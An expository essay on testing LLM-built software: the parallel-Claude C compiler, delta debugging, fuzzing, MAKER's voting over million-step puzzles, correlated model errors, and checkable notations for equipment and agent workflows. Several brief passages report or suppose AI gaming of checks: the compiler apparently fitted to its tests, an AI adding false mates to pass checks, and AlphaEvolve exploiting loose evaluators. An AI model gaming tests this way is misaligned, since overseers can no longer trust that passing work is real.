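A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine instructions a processor runs. A large C program such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has thousands of source files. The compiler turns each one into an object file of machine code, and a linker joins the object files into a runnable program. Compilers sometimes crash or reject a valid file. A miscompilation is worse, because the compiler reports no error and the finished program does the wrong thing.

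In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how LLMs wrote a C compiler from scratch. For two weeks, he ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents that could edit files and run programs. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The compiler, called Claude's C Compiler (CCC), could build a Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. Carlini spent most of his effort on the harness, meaning the tests and other software around the agents.

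### Many small tests, then one large one

Each agent ran in an endless loop. When one session ended, another began in a fresh environment with the same instructions. No person or supervising agent assigned tasks. To claim one, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to pick another.

This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of tests. A typical compiler test is a short C program with its expected output, and it passes or fails independently of the others. Sixteen agents could each take a different failing test and use it to check whether their repair had worked. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source project, such as the SQLite database or the Lua language, and tried to get it to compile.

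The agents had no such choice of tasks with the Linux kernel, because a failed build or boot is a single result for thousands of files. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. The kernel's code probably triggered many other bugs, but the agents couldn't work on those while the first one blocked progress.

### Replacing part of the kernel

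Carlini's solution relied on GCC, an established compiler that already builds a working kernel:

1. The harness picks a random subset of the kernel's files. CCC compiles these, and GCC compiles all the others.
2. The linker joins the object files, and a test shows whether the kernel works.
3. If it works, the problem isn't in CCC's subset.
4. If it doesn't work, GCC recompiles some of the files in the subset and the test runs again, which narrows the search.

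Agents with different random subsets tended to find different bad files, so they could fix different bugs at the same time.

The harness uses GCC as an oracle by swapping one compiler's version of a file for the other's and checking whether the kernel still works. It doesn't compare GCC's machine code with CCC's, because two correct compilers can produce different instructions for the same file. Proving that both versions always behave alike would be a separate and harder job.

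Suppose, as an invented example, that a kernel has 3,000 files and CCC miscompiles exactly one of them. CCC compiles 1,500 files and GCC compiles the rest. If the kernel breaks, the bad file is among the 1,500 that CCC compiled. Otherwise, it is among those that GCC compiled. Each further build halves the remaining candidates, so 12 builds are enough to find the file, since 2¹² = 4,096 is more than 3,000.

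Now suppose there are 20 bad files. A random half of the kernel avoids all of them about once in a million attempts, so the first build almost certainly fails and reveals very little. An agent can still reach a bad file by always following a half that fails, but 16 agents that split the files in the same way would all reach the same one. A random 5% of the kernel, or 150 files, contains one bad file on average. The chance that it contains none is about

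0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In that case, a single build rules out faults in 150 files, except those that appear only in combination with other files. The other 64% of subsets break the kernel, and eight more builds are enough to isolate one bad file among 150. If 16 agents each find one of the 20 bad files at random, they find about 11 different files.

Carlini divided the test by kernel file, without having to change the compiler's design. The compiler kept the usual modules, including a parser, an optimizer and a code generator for each type of processor. Kernel files don't correspond to these modules. One bug in a code generator can break fifty kernel files, and one kernel file can trigger bugs in two modules. Finding a bad file therefore gives the agent an input that exposes a bug, but the agent still has to find the bug in the compiler. Dividing the test also made the verification target smaller,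 because each build tested only whether the kernel works when CCC compiles particular files and GCC compiles the rest.

### Files that fail only together

Some failures remained even after CCC could successfully compile each file in a mixed kernel, so Carlini had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Code in one file passes a small number to code in another, using a processor register that can hold a larger number. CCC's version of the first file leaves rubbish in the unused half of the register, and its version of the second wrongly reads the whole register. The kernel still works if GCC compiles the first file, because the unused half then happens to be zero, or if GCC compiles the second, because GCC's version ignores the unused half. It breaks only when CCC compiles both.

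Simple halving can't find such a pair. If the two files fall into different halves, the kernel works whichever half CCC compiles, so the search can't narrow down the files any further. Testing every pair among 3,000 files would take about 4.5 million builds.

*Delta debugging* solves this problem. Zeller developed it after a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working with a program of his, and he describes it in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999). The release had changed 178,000 lines, and his prototype took a few hours to trace the failure to a single change. Zeller calls a failure that needs a combination of changes *interference*. When each half of the changes passes alone but the two halves fail together, his algorithm searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place. The table applies one of his examples to eight files, of which 3 and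 6 fail only together.

| Build | Files from CCC | Kernel | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | works | the failure needs files from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | works | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | fails | the first file is 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | fails | the first file is 3 |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | fails | the second file is 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | works | the second file is 6 |

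For one such pair among 3,000 files, this takes a few dozen builds at most. If the failure needs all the files at once, the number of builds grows in proportion to the number of files but stays below two per file.

The algorithm finds a smallest possible set only under certain conditions. One condition, which Zeller calls monotony, is that if a set of changes causes the failure, adding more changes never stops it. Compilers can violate this. Suppose CCC arranges the fields of a data structure in the wrong order. Two files that share the structure will work together if CCC compiles both, but not if GCC compiles one of them. The mixed kernel then fails even though a kernel compiled entirely by CCC would work. This is still a real fault, since CCC has broken a convention that other compilers follow, but an agent that only needs to produce a bootable kernel could spend time on it unnecessarily.

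Some mixtures may not link, so they neither pass nor fail the test. Zeller's extended algorithm counts these results as unresolved and tries again with smaller groups, which requires more tests.

### What the method requires

Compiler writers were swapping parts in this way long before LLMs. Whalley, in *Automatic Isolation of Compiler Errors*, describes a tool that took some of a program's functions from the compiler under test and the rest from a trusted one, then used halving to find the first function that the new compiler got wrong. Owen (1996), in *So Optimization Breaks Your Code*, did the same with object files, and estimated that finding E bad files among N takes at most about

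2 · E · log₂ N

test runs. For 20 bad files among 3,000, that is about 460. In the case that prompted Owen to write his tool, a scientific program had 117 parts, and 23 runs identified two that gave wrong results. The compiler project LLVM has a script that swaps object files between a working build and a broken one.

All these tools need a trusted implementation, which can be another version of the program being tested. Owen's was the same program compiled with optimizations turned off, and Zeller's was the previous release. A team that wants a faster, newer or translated version of existing software therefore often has one already, but a team building something with no working predecessor does not.

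The parts must also be interchangeable. C files suit this because compilers process them separately, but object files from two compilers only work together if the compilers agree on things like which registers carry a function's arguments. Whalley points out that his two compilers had to use similar conventions for calling functions. If a program's parts depend on each other's internal details, replacing one can break the program even when the replacement is correct.

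Whalley's tool could also search inside the compiler. Optimization rewrites a program in small steps, each of which should leave its behaviour unchanged. The tool used binary search to find the first step that made the output wrong, each time stopping optimization after a chosen number of steps and running the result. In one trial with a planted error, it found the faulty step among 13,955 with 16 builds. Unlike a search by file, this method leads directly to the faulty code in the compiler, but it requires a compiler that can stop optimizing partway and still produce a program that runs.

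These searches can find only the faults that the test of the whole program detects. In Owen's case, one of the two bad parts affected results that the program's user had never looked at. A kernel can boot without running most of its code, so a file could pass every time even if CCC had miscompiled a rarely used function in it.

### Short logs, fixed samples and regression checks

Carlini designed the rest of the harness for agents that begin each session with no memory of the last. Agents kept README files and progress notes up to date for later sessions. Because long output takes up the limited text an LLM can work with, tests printed a few lines at most and wrote the details to a log. Each error appeared on one line with the word ERROR and its cause, so a simple text search would find it. The harness also calculated summary figures in advance.

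Agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so a failure in a test that had passed earlier meant that something had broken. A new sample each time could have hidden the change. The sample differed between agents so that together they covered more of the suite. Sixteen independent 10% samples contain about 81% of the tests between them, and sixteen 1% samples about 15%, so fast runs can't replace full ones.

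Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. He writes that the task verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. Some readers doubted how autonomous the project was for this reason. One commenter in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* points out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way out when all 16 agents were stuck. The comment is fair, because although the agents wrote the compiler, a person decided what counted as progress.

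### Limits of the finished compiler

Carlini lists several limits. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the kernel allows 32 kilobytes of code for this stage. CCC's code for it took more than 60 kilobytes, so the build used GCC instead. CCC's own assembler and linker were still buggy, and his demonstration used GCC's. The compiler could build many projects but not all. Even with every optimization turned on, its programs ran more slowly than GCC's with none. He tried hard to fix some of these problems but only partly succeeded.

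In an independent test, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), CCC compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux 6.9 kernel without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini's use of GCC's assembler and linker may explain why his kernel worked. Either way, counting files that compile without errors is a poor substitute for testing the whole program. In the same comparison, a copy of SQLite compiled by CCC answered every query correctly, but took over two hours to run a benchmark that a copy compiled by GCC without optimization finished in about ten seconds. A test that only compares answers would miss this difference in speed.

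### Whether the compiler was fitted to its tests

Code is fitted to a test suite when it passes those tests but fails on similar inputs outside the suite. In the extreme case, the program stores the expected answers. Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, makes a milder criticism of CCC in *The Claude C Compiler*. He calls CCC a milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but thinks several design choices aim at passing tests and that it will not generalize well beyond them. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized his review, the most serious example is that CCC did not read the real system headers, the files that describe what an operating system offers to C programs. Its own code instead contained the parts its tests needed.

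One early failure fits this criticism. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "hello world" program in the project's instructions didn't compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because CCC looked for two standard headers in the wrong places.

*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes tests of CCC by someone who has written several compilers and a sentence-by-sentence commentary on the C standard. He tried rare features and odd cases from that commentary, and CCC handled many of them, which a compiler fitted closely to common programs would not. But it accepted many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same name twice in one place. He blames the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The tests used during development may also have contributed, because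 a working kernel contains no invalid C for a compiler to reject, so mixing CCC's output with GCC's could not have exposed this weakness.

He also found code for an optimization that avoids computing the same expression twice, but in the few programs he tried, the machine code still computed it twice. The programs gave the right answers, so comparing their output would not reveal the problem. A suitable test would compile a program with a repeated expression and inspect the machine code.

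The best evidence about how CCC handles valid programs comes from Csmith and YARPGen, fuzzers that generate random C programs as test inputs. YARPGen predicts what each program should print, while Csmith needs a comparison between two compilers' results. According to a report on the project's GitHub page, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both tools, wanted to know how serious the faults were.

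He ran YARPGen until CCC miscompiled something, then used an automatic reducer to shrink the program to a few lines. This is delta debugging applied to an input. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller describes how 896 lines of a web page crashed a browser and his algorithm reduced them to the one line responsible. The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear, although removing two at once might still leave a smaller failing input.

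Regehr gave each reduced program to Codex and asked for a repair and a regression test. One bug came from treating certain numbers as if they could never exceed 2,147,483,647, when their type allows values almost twice as large, so dividing a large number could give the wrong result. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no miscompilation. Neither did about 200,000 from Csmith, which had played no part in choosing the repairs. If CCC still miscompiled a share q of a fuzzer's programs, the chance of seeing no failure in 200,000 independent tests would be

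(1 − q)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This drops below 5% once q exceeds about 1 in 67,000. The original failure rates were about 1 in 7 for Csmith and 1 in 20 for YARPGen.

Regehr's result is strong evidence against the idea that CCC worked only on its own tests. He notes that the compiler could have been so specialized to those tests that no small set of repairs would make it work more generally. But the result covers only the kinds of programs the two fuzzers generate, and he expects other programs to expose more bugs. He describes the 11 bugs as basic mistakes, the kind a programmer makes without reading the C standard carefully, and says a serious compiler would not contain them.

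The reducer itself caused one failure when it turned a program into one with *undefined behaviour*, for which the C standard allows any result. There was no longer a bug to fix, but Codex tried to fix one anyway and went badly wrong, and Regehr had to notice this and discard the work. A reducer needs to check that each smaller program is still valid C and that the two compilers still give different results for it.

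## A million-step puzzle divided into single moves

Carlini split up a test so that sixteen agents could work on different files. A team can also split the work itself, until each call to an LLM involves one small decision. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with a system called MAKER, which solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

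The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the smallest on top, must be moved from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. Reasoning models from 2025 that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, but as the number grew they soon failed every time. An LLM that gets 99% of its moves right makes its first mistake, on average, at about the hundredth move.

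An LLM could instead write a short program that solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to know how far LLM calls alone could get through a long procedure.

### One move per call

Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The call returns a move and the resulting position, which the next call receives. No call receives the earlier history, so a long record can't interfere with its output.

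The strategy fixes every move, so the team could test models on random steps and compare the results with the right answers. From the error rates, Meyerson and colleagues projected what a full run would cost with a 95% chance of no mistakes:

| Model | Wrong answers per call | Lead in votes needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
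| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |

They chose gpt-4.1-mini because the service that ran the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. Even with an error rate of 0.22% per move, a run with one call per move would make its first error after about 450 moves on average.

### What a lead of three or four votes buys

MAKER therefore repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that only two answers compete, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and that the calls are independent. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have w + k votes. A particular sequence of this kind has probability

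p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w

Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k)

The winning sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Since every sequence has such a mirror image, the odds of a right decision are also (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which means that

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three makes the odds of a correct step 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1, but a million-step run still succeeds only about 34% of the time. A lead of four takes roughly one more call per step and raises the odds to about 96 million to 1, so the run succeeds about 99% of the time. At gpt-4.1-mini's measured error rate, the formula gives a success rate of about 99% for the whole run with a lead of three.

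Longer tasks need few extra votes. If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, raising the winning answer's required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be about as reliable. Larger steps need far more calls. A call that makes 1,000 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so getting even two matching correct answers would take about 46,000 calls on average.

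### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the words and word fragments that LLMs process). Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to reason in circles. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it had more effect on the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run would have one or two such steps. The team found many more when it accepted long answers and used a program to repair bad formatting, and fewer when it discarded both kinds of answer. Repairing bad formatting can therefore do harm, because it is a sign that the reasoning may be wrong too.

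### When the votes share a mistake

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Some answers treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, which placed disk 13 on top of disk 2. The right answer eventually won the vote, but this step clearly had a much lower p than most.

A single hard step can ruin a run. Suppose the model gives the right answer to one step only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The formula gives that step a 23% chance of success if the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, 16% with a lead of four and under 2% with a lead of ten. Requiring a larger lead makes this step more likely to fail, even though it makes the other million steps safer. The average error rate would not reveal the problem, and a random sample of 10,000 steps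 would have only about a 1% chance of including that step.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers must swap sides along a row of 2n + 1 squares. They gave o4-mini the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes. It solved 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, although the n = 13 puzzle takes only 195 moves. Most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. It typically left out one red checker from a long row, which made the board one square too short.

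Counting the checkers would catch that mistake. MAKER's format check did something similar for the Towers of Hanoi by requiring each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, without testing it, that numbering the checkers or squares might prevent the mistake, since the disks in the Towers of Hanoi are numbered.

Their remedy divides the puzzle less finely. When the votes on a move disagree, their system also asks for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and counts the answers that these longer sequences give for the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 13, using almost five times as many tokens. Dividing the puzzle into single moves had made the hardest move at n = 15 harder for GPT-5.2. The model got that move right half the time when a call started there, 74% of the time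 when the call started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

### Votes from different models

Another possible remedy is to use several models. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different steps, so combining models might help in their puzzle. Combining them can help much less on questions with a tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

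The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they make errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same case 0.01% of the time, or about 100 times in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, close to what the researchers measured, this rises to about 2,600.

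In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different developers' families didn't help much. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one of their methods, and rose slightly with another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate models doesn't automatically make a committee more reliable.

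Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about two contradictory claims separately, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, each model's answers are consistent and the method misses the error.

### Agreement and the rules of the puzzle

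At step 10,241, the two kinds of wrong answer contained the same illegal move and differed only in how the resulting position was written down. MAKER's format check allowed both because all 20 disks were present. A few lines of code could have rejected them by checking that the moved disk came from the top of its peg and didn't land on a smaller one.

A legality check can miss mistakes, because moving the smallest disk in the wrong direction is legal but departs from the strategy. A program can make up for this by replaying the whole list of moves and checking that all the disks end up on the right peg, which takes about a million simple comparisons. If the list passes, it solves the puzzle, even if many LLM calls made the same mistake. Voting only shows which answer the model gives most often, so someone who needs a solution should use the replay, and can keep voting to reduce errors.

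Even an imperfect checker can replace many votes. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) considers a solver that is right 55% of the time and a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so an answer that passes five such checks is over 99.9% likely to be right. Voting needs about 1,400 samples to guarantee the same reliability. Both figures assume independence, and five checkers that miss the same errors would be little better than one.

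When a task has no rules that a program can apply, agreement among answers may be the best evidence available. The strength of that evidence depends on how the wrong answers are spread. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if no wrong answer ever accounts for more than a third of a model's errors, any answer the model gives more than a third of the time must be right. If all the errors are the same misreading, no level of agreement short of unanimity is enough. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), letting a model reason before it answers reduces its errors but makes the remaining ones more alike, so voting corrects fewer of them.

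### What single-move division takes for granted

MAKER needs a strategy that already works. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the project, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let LLM calls propose and vote on how to divide a task. The system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right. This is encouraging, but people already know how to break multiplication into smaller multiplications and additions.

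The method also needs a short and complete description of the current state. For the puzzle, the positions of the 20 disks and the last move are enough. An LLM that changes one function in a large program may need information about code in hundreds of other files, and it may not be obvious which ones.

Finally, each step must have a right answer that doesn't depend on a judgement about the overall aim. A move in the puzzle is right if it follows the strategy, and a mathematical proof guarantees that such moves lead to the goal. The steps in a business decision are often less independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of sales-tax decisions, points out that one wrong classification can affect the choice of country, the tax rate and any exemption. Multiplying the accuracies of the separate steps can then underestimate or overestimate the accuracy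 of the whole decision. A proof divided according to how its results depend on each other is more like the puzzle, because each result has an exact statement.

### Factored cognition and summaries of whole books

Long before MAKER, researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, hoped to divide thinking in general. Ought, a research organization, used the term *factored cognition* for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes for a task and 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every assistant has 100 more, the team has over 10,000 people and about 2,500 hours of working time, though nobody works more than 15 minutes. Ought's later primer, also called *Factored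 Cognition*, contrasts systems in which people supervise each step of the reasoning with systems in which they supervise only the final result.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this idea on novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People who had not read the book could judge each summary against the short text it was based on. Without the division, someone would have had to read the whole book, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. The division also made errors easier to find, because a person could trace a doubtful fact back through the summaries to the original passage.

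The finished summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. They usually contained important events, but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary follows him from his childhood through his marriage and early career to the presidency, while the model's best-rated summary begins with his election in 2008. A summary by an earlier version of the model mentioned a woman named Laura with breast cancer, without explaining what she had to do with the book. That sentence may be a fair summary of its passage, and someone who saw only the passage might have approved it.

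Passing summaries from one level to the next also gives errors more chances to accumulate. Aksu calculates an example in which each task splits into three parts, the smallest parts are right 55% of the time, and combining correct parts works 90% of the time. Without checks, the result is right about 15% of the time after one level of division and 0.3% after two. Checking every part and every combination can prevent this decline, but Aksu's proof assumes that the whole is right whenever every step is right.

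That assumption can fail for a novel. Suppose chapter 2 of a detective story mentions an unlocked window, and chapter 20 reveals that the murderer came through it. A summary of chapter 2 can reasonably leave out the window, and then no later summary can explain the murder. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages as context, but the window matters because of a later passage. Every summary could pass a check against its own source text, and only a reader of the whole book would notice the omission.

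## New notations for machine parts and agent workflows

Programs and lists of puzzle moves come with rules that a computer can apply. A compiler rejects a malformed C file, and a few lines of code can replay a million moves. Engineering models and plans for teams of AI agents come with far fewer such rules. Two papers try to change this by introducing notations that an AI system or a person can write in. *Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) proposes one for physical equipment, and *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) proposes one for workflows in which several LLM-based agents share a job.

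### Equipment described as text

Engineers usually design equipment as a three-dimensional model, which records where each object is but often not how it should relate to the others. Software that checks these models looks for solid objects that overlap, so it can report a clash wherever a pipe passes through a wall, even if the pipe belongs there. Other checks identify objects by name, so a rule for names starting with "SERVER" will miss an object whose name starts with "DELL". Song argues that designers learn to ignore the reports because so many are false alarms.

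Song's notation, the Assembly Definition Language, separates a design into three kinds of text file:

- **Part files** describe each component, including its type, size, power use and connectors.
- **Relation files** say how parts belong together. A *mate* means that one part fits into or onto another, and a *connection* means that a signal, power or material flows between them.
- **Layout files** give positions.

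Positions have their own files, so a reviewer who sees a changed line in one knows that something has moved and that the parts themselves are the same. In Song's plan, design software builds the 3D model from these files.

Song sorts the checks into layers, with the cheapest first:

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| L0 | The text follows the rules of the file format |
| L1 | Each part has the required fields, with values of the right kind |
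| L2 | Every part that a file mentions exists, and mated parts have matching connectors |
| L3 | The design follows engineering rules about power, weight and space |
| L4a | Simple boxes drawn around the parts don't overlap, and aisles are wide enough |
| L4b | The exact shapes don't collide |
| L5 | Simulations of heat, airflow and strength give acceptable results |
| L6 | A qualified engineer approves the design |

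Song's prototype, piki, runs L0 to L4a and leaves the rest to other software and to people. At L3, for example, it adds up the power that devices draw from each outlet of a power strip. Three 600-watt servers on an outlet rated for 1,600 watts fail the check because they need 1,800. At L4a, piki checks for collisions using boxes around the parts, which is fast but crude. If two boxes don't overlap, the parts inside them can't collide, but boxes can overlap even when the parts don't touch, as when one part is tucked into the corner of an L-shaped bracket.

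### A module in the wrong port

Suppose a network switch has a port for SFP+ modules, which carry 10 gigabits per second, and a designer gives it an SFP28 module, made for 25. The two types have the same outer shape, so the module slides in, but it may not work. A simplified version of the files looks like this:

```
id: SWITCH-01
family: SwitchFamily
interfaces:
  - id: port-1
    interface_type: SFP+

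id: MODULE-01
family: ModuleFamily
interfaces:
  - id: plug
    interface_type: SFP28

type: module-in-port
parent: SWITCH-01/port-1
child: MODULE-01/plug
```

The first two blocks are parts, and the third is the mate. L0 passes because the text is well formed, and L1 passes because no field is missing. L2 confirms that both parts exist, compares their connector types and fails. The diagnostic identifies the broken rule and the parts involved, so the designer or an AI agent knows what to replace. No other automatic layer would find this fault, because the module draws little power and would pass even a check of the exact shapes.

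L2 can only compare what the files declare. If the designer had mistakenly copied the module's type from the catalogue as SFP+, every layer up to L4b would pass, and the fault would appear when someone switched on the equipment. The parts data therefore belongs to the trusted base.

Mates carry a similar risk. They specify which parts should touch, and the checker skips those pairs when it looks for collisions, so a false mate can hide a real one. An AI system rewarded for each passed check might learn to add false mates, much as AlphaEvolve exploited loose evaluators.

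Engineers sometimes have good reasons to break a rule, for instance when the columns of an old building leave too little room for an aisle. Song wants each exception to have a file that records the reason, who approved it and any extra tests it requires. So far, piki can only skip a rule or turn its failures into warnings.

### Fifteen planted faults and four untested predictions

Song wrote three sample designs in the notation: an extension to a room of telecom racks, a data centre in a container and a mechanical keyboard. All three passed piki's checks. Song then planted 15 faults in the telecom design. Four were mismatched connectors, three were references to missing parts, four were power overloads, two put servers in the same slots and two made aisles too narrow. The prototype found all 15 with no false alarms, and a full check took less than 200 milliseconds.

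Every planted fault broke a rule that piki already had, so the result doesn't show what share of engineers' real mistakes it would catch. Song didn't run an existing checker on the same faults, and argues that a comparison would mean little because 3D models lack the information needed to detect seven of them.

The samples also show that the results depend heavily on the checking software. Before Song planted any faults, the telecom design produced a warning that the gap between two racks was −600 mm, when it should have been at least 600 mm. A negative gap means the racks overlap, so either the layout or piki's measurement is probably wrong, but the design still passes. In the data-centre sample, an earlier version of piki silently dropped some of the positions written in the files. Writing the files more carefully would not have prevented this bug, which Song has since fixed.

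Song makes four predictions about AI agents that use the notation:

1. Agents that receive pass-or-fail results will produce designs with fewer violations than agents that receive only a description of the task.
2. This will hold when both groups use the same model on equally difficult tasks.
3. Agents will correct errors faster if the results are sorted by layer than if they form a flat list.
4. Designs that pass will lead to fewer collisions and assembly failures later than designs with coarser checks or none.

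Nobody has tested these predictions yet. Song has designed a benchmark for the first three, in which agents turn written requirements for telecom racks into the notation, but reports no results from it. The first prediction is likely to hold, because an agent that learns which rules it broke should break fewer of them when the same checker counts violations again. Song calls the fourth a long-term goal. If confirmed, it would be much stronger evidence for the notation, because it concerns what happens to real equipment.

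### Workflows with typed messages

Most safeguards for AI agents work while the agents are running. A filter can block a harmful message, but it can't report a missing approval step on a path that no agent has taken yet. Flandre and colleagues want to find such faults while someone is still designing the workflow. Their notation describes a workflow with six elements:

- agents, each with a role
- state variables, which last from one round to the next, such as an account's trust score
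- message types, such as observation, plan or decision
- blocks, which are kinds of action, such as assessing a post or enforcing a policy
- execution edges, which show which block's output goes to which other block
- guards, which are conditions for running a block, such as "the account is not banned"

The execution edges are not allowed to form a loop. Feedback passes through the state variables instead. For example, a ban changes an account's status, which limits what the user can do in the next round.

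The verifier applies twelve rules to this description. One rule requires the workflow to combine evidence from several sources before changing a state variable. Suppose a social network gives each account a trust score of 100, deducts 30 points for a violation and bans accounts that fall below 50. One agent flags a post, and another upholds a user's complaint about the same post. If each finding changes the score directly, the score falls to 40 and the poster loses the account over a single post. If a block merges the two findings first, the score falls only to 70. The verifier can detect the missing merge without the point values, because the description shows that two streams of observations lead to a block that changes the trust score and that nothing merges them first.

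Another rule requires that users can still appeal after a penalty. On Wikipedia, people appeal by writing on a page, so a user banned from writing on any page can't reach a review process even if the workflow includes one. The verifier finds this fault by checking whether an appeal still has a route to the review block when the restrictions apply.

Flandre and colleagues tried the rules on three use cases: moderating accounts on a social network, controlling the quality of Wikipedia edits, and settling disputes between Wikipedia editors who keep undoing each other's changes. They made 48 workflows from these. Half were correct, 12 had one fault, seven had two and five had three, for a total of 41 faults. The verifier found every fault (a recall of 1.000) and raised no false alarms (a precision of 1.000). It also gave the expected results on 168 variants that kept the logic but split agents,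 merged them or added new ones in between.

The team created the faults by breaking the verifier's own rules, which makes these perfect scores less impressive. Flandre and colleagues say that the experiment tests whether their software applies the rules correctly, and that real workflows may have faults outside the rules. They mention a study of 1,642 recorded agent runs that traced 44.2% of the problems to poor system design. That category includes ambiguous prompts, which their notation doesn't describe, so the share of problems their rules could prevent is unknown.

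### Which facts make a fault visible

A rule can only use facts that the notation records:

| Fault | Facts the checker needs |
|---|---|
| A module doesn't work in its port | The connector type of each part, and which part goes where |
| A power strip is overloaded | The power each device draws, the strip's rating, and which device uses which outlet |
| One post costs a user two penalties | Which messages are evidence, and which blocks change the trust score |
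| A ban falls on the person who reported a post instead of its author | Whose identity each message carries |
| A chip assembly is a thousand times too large | The unit of length |

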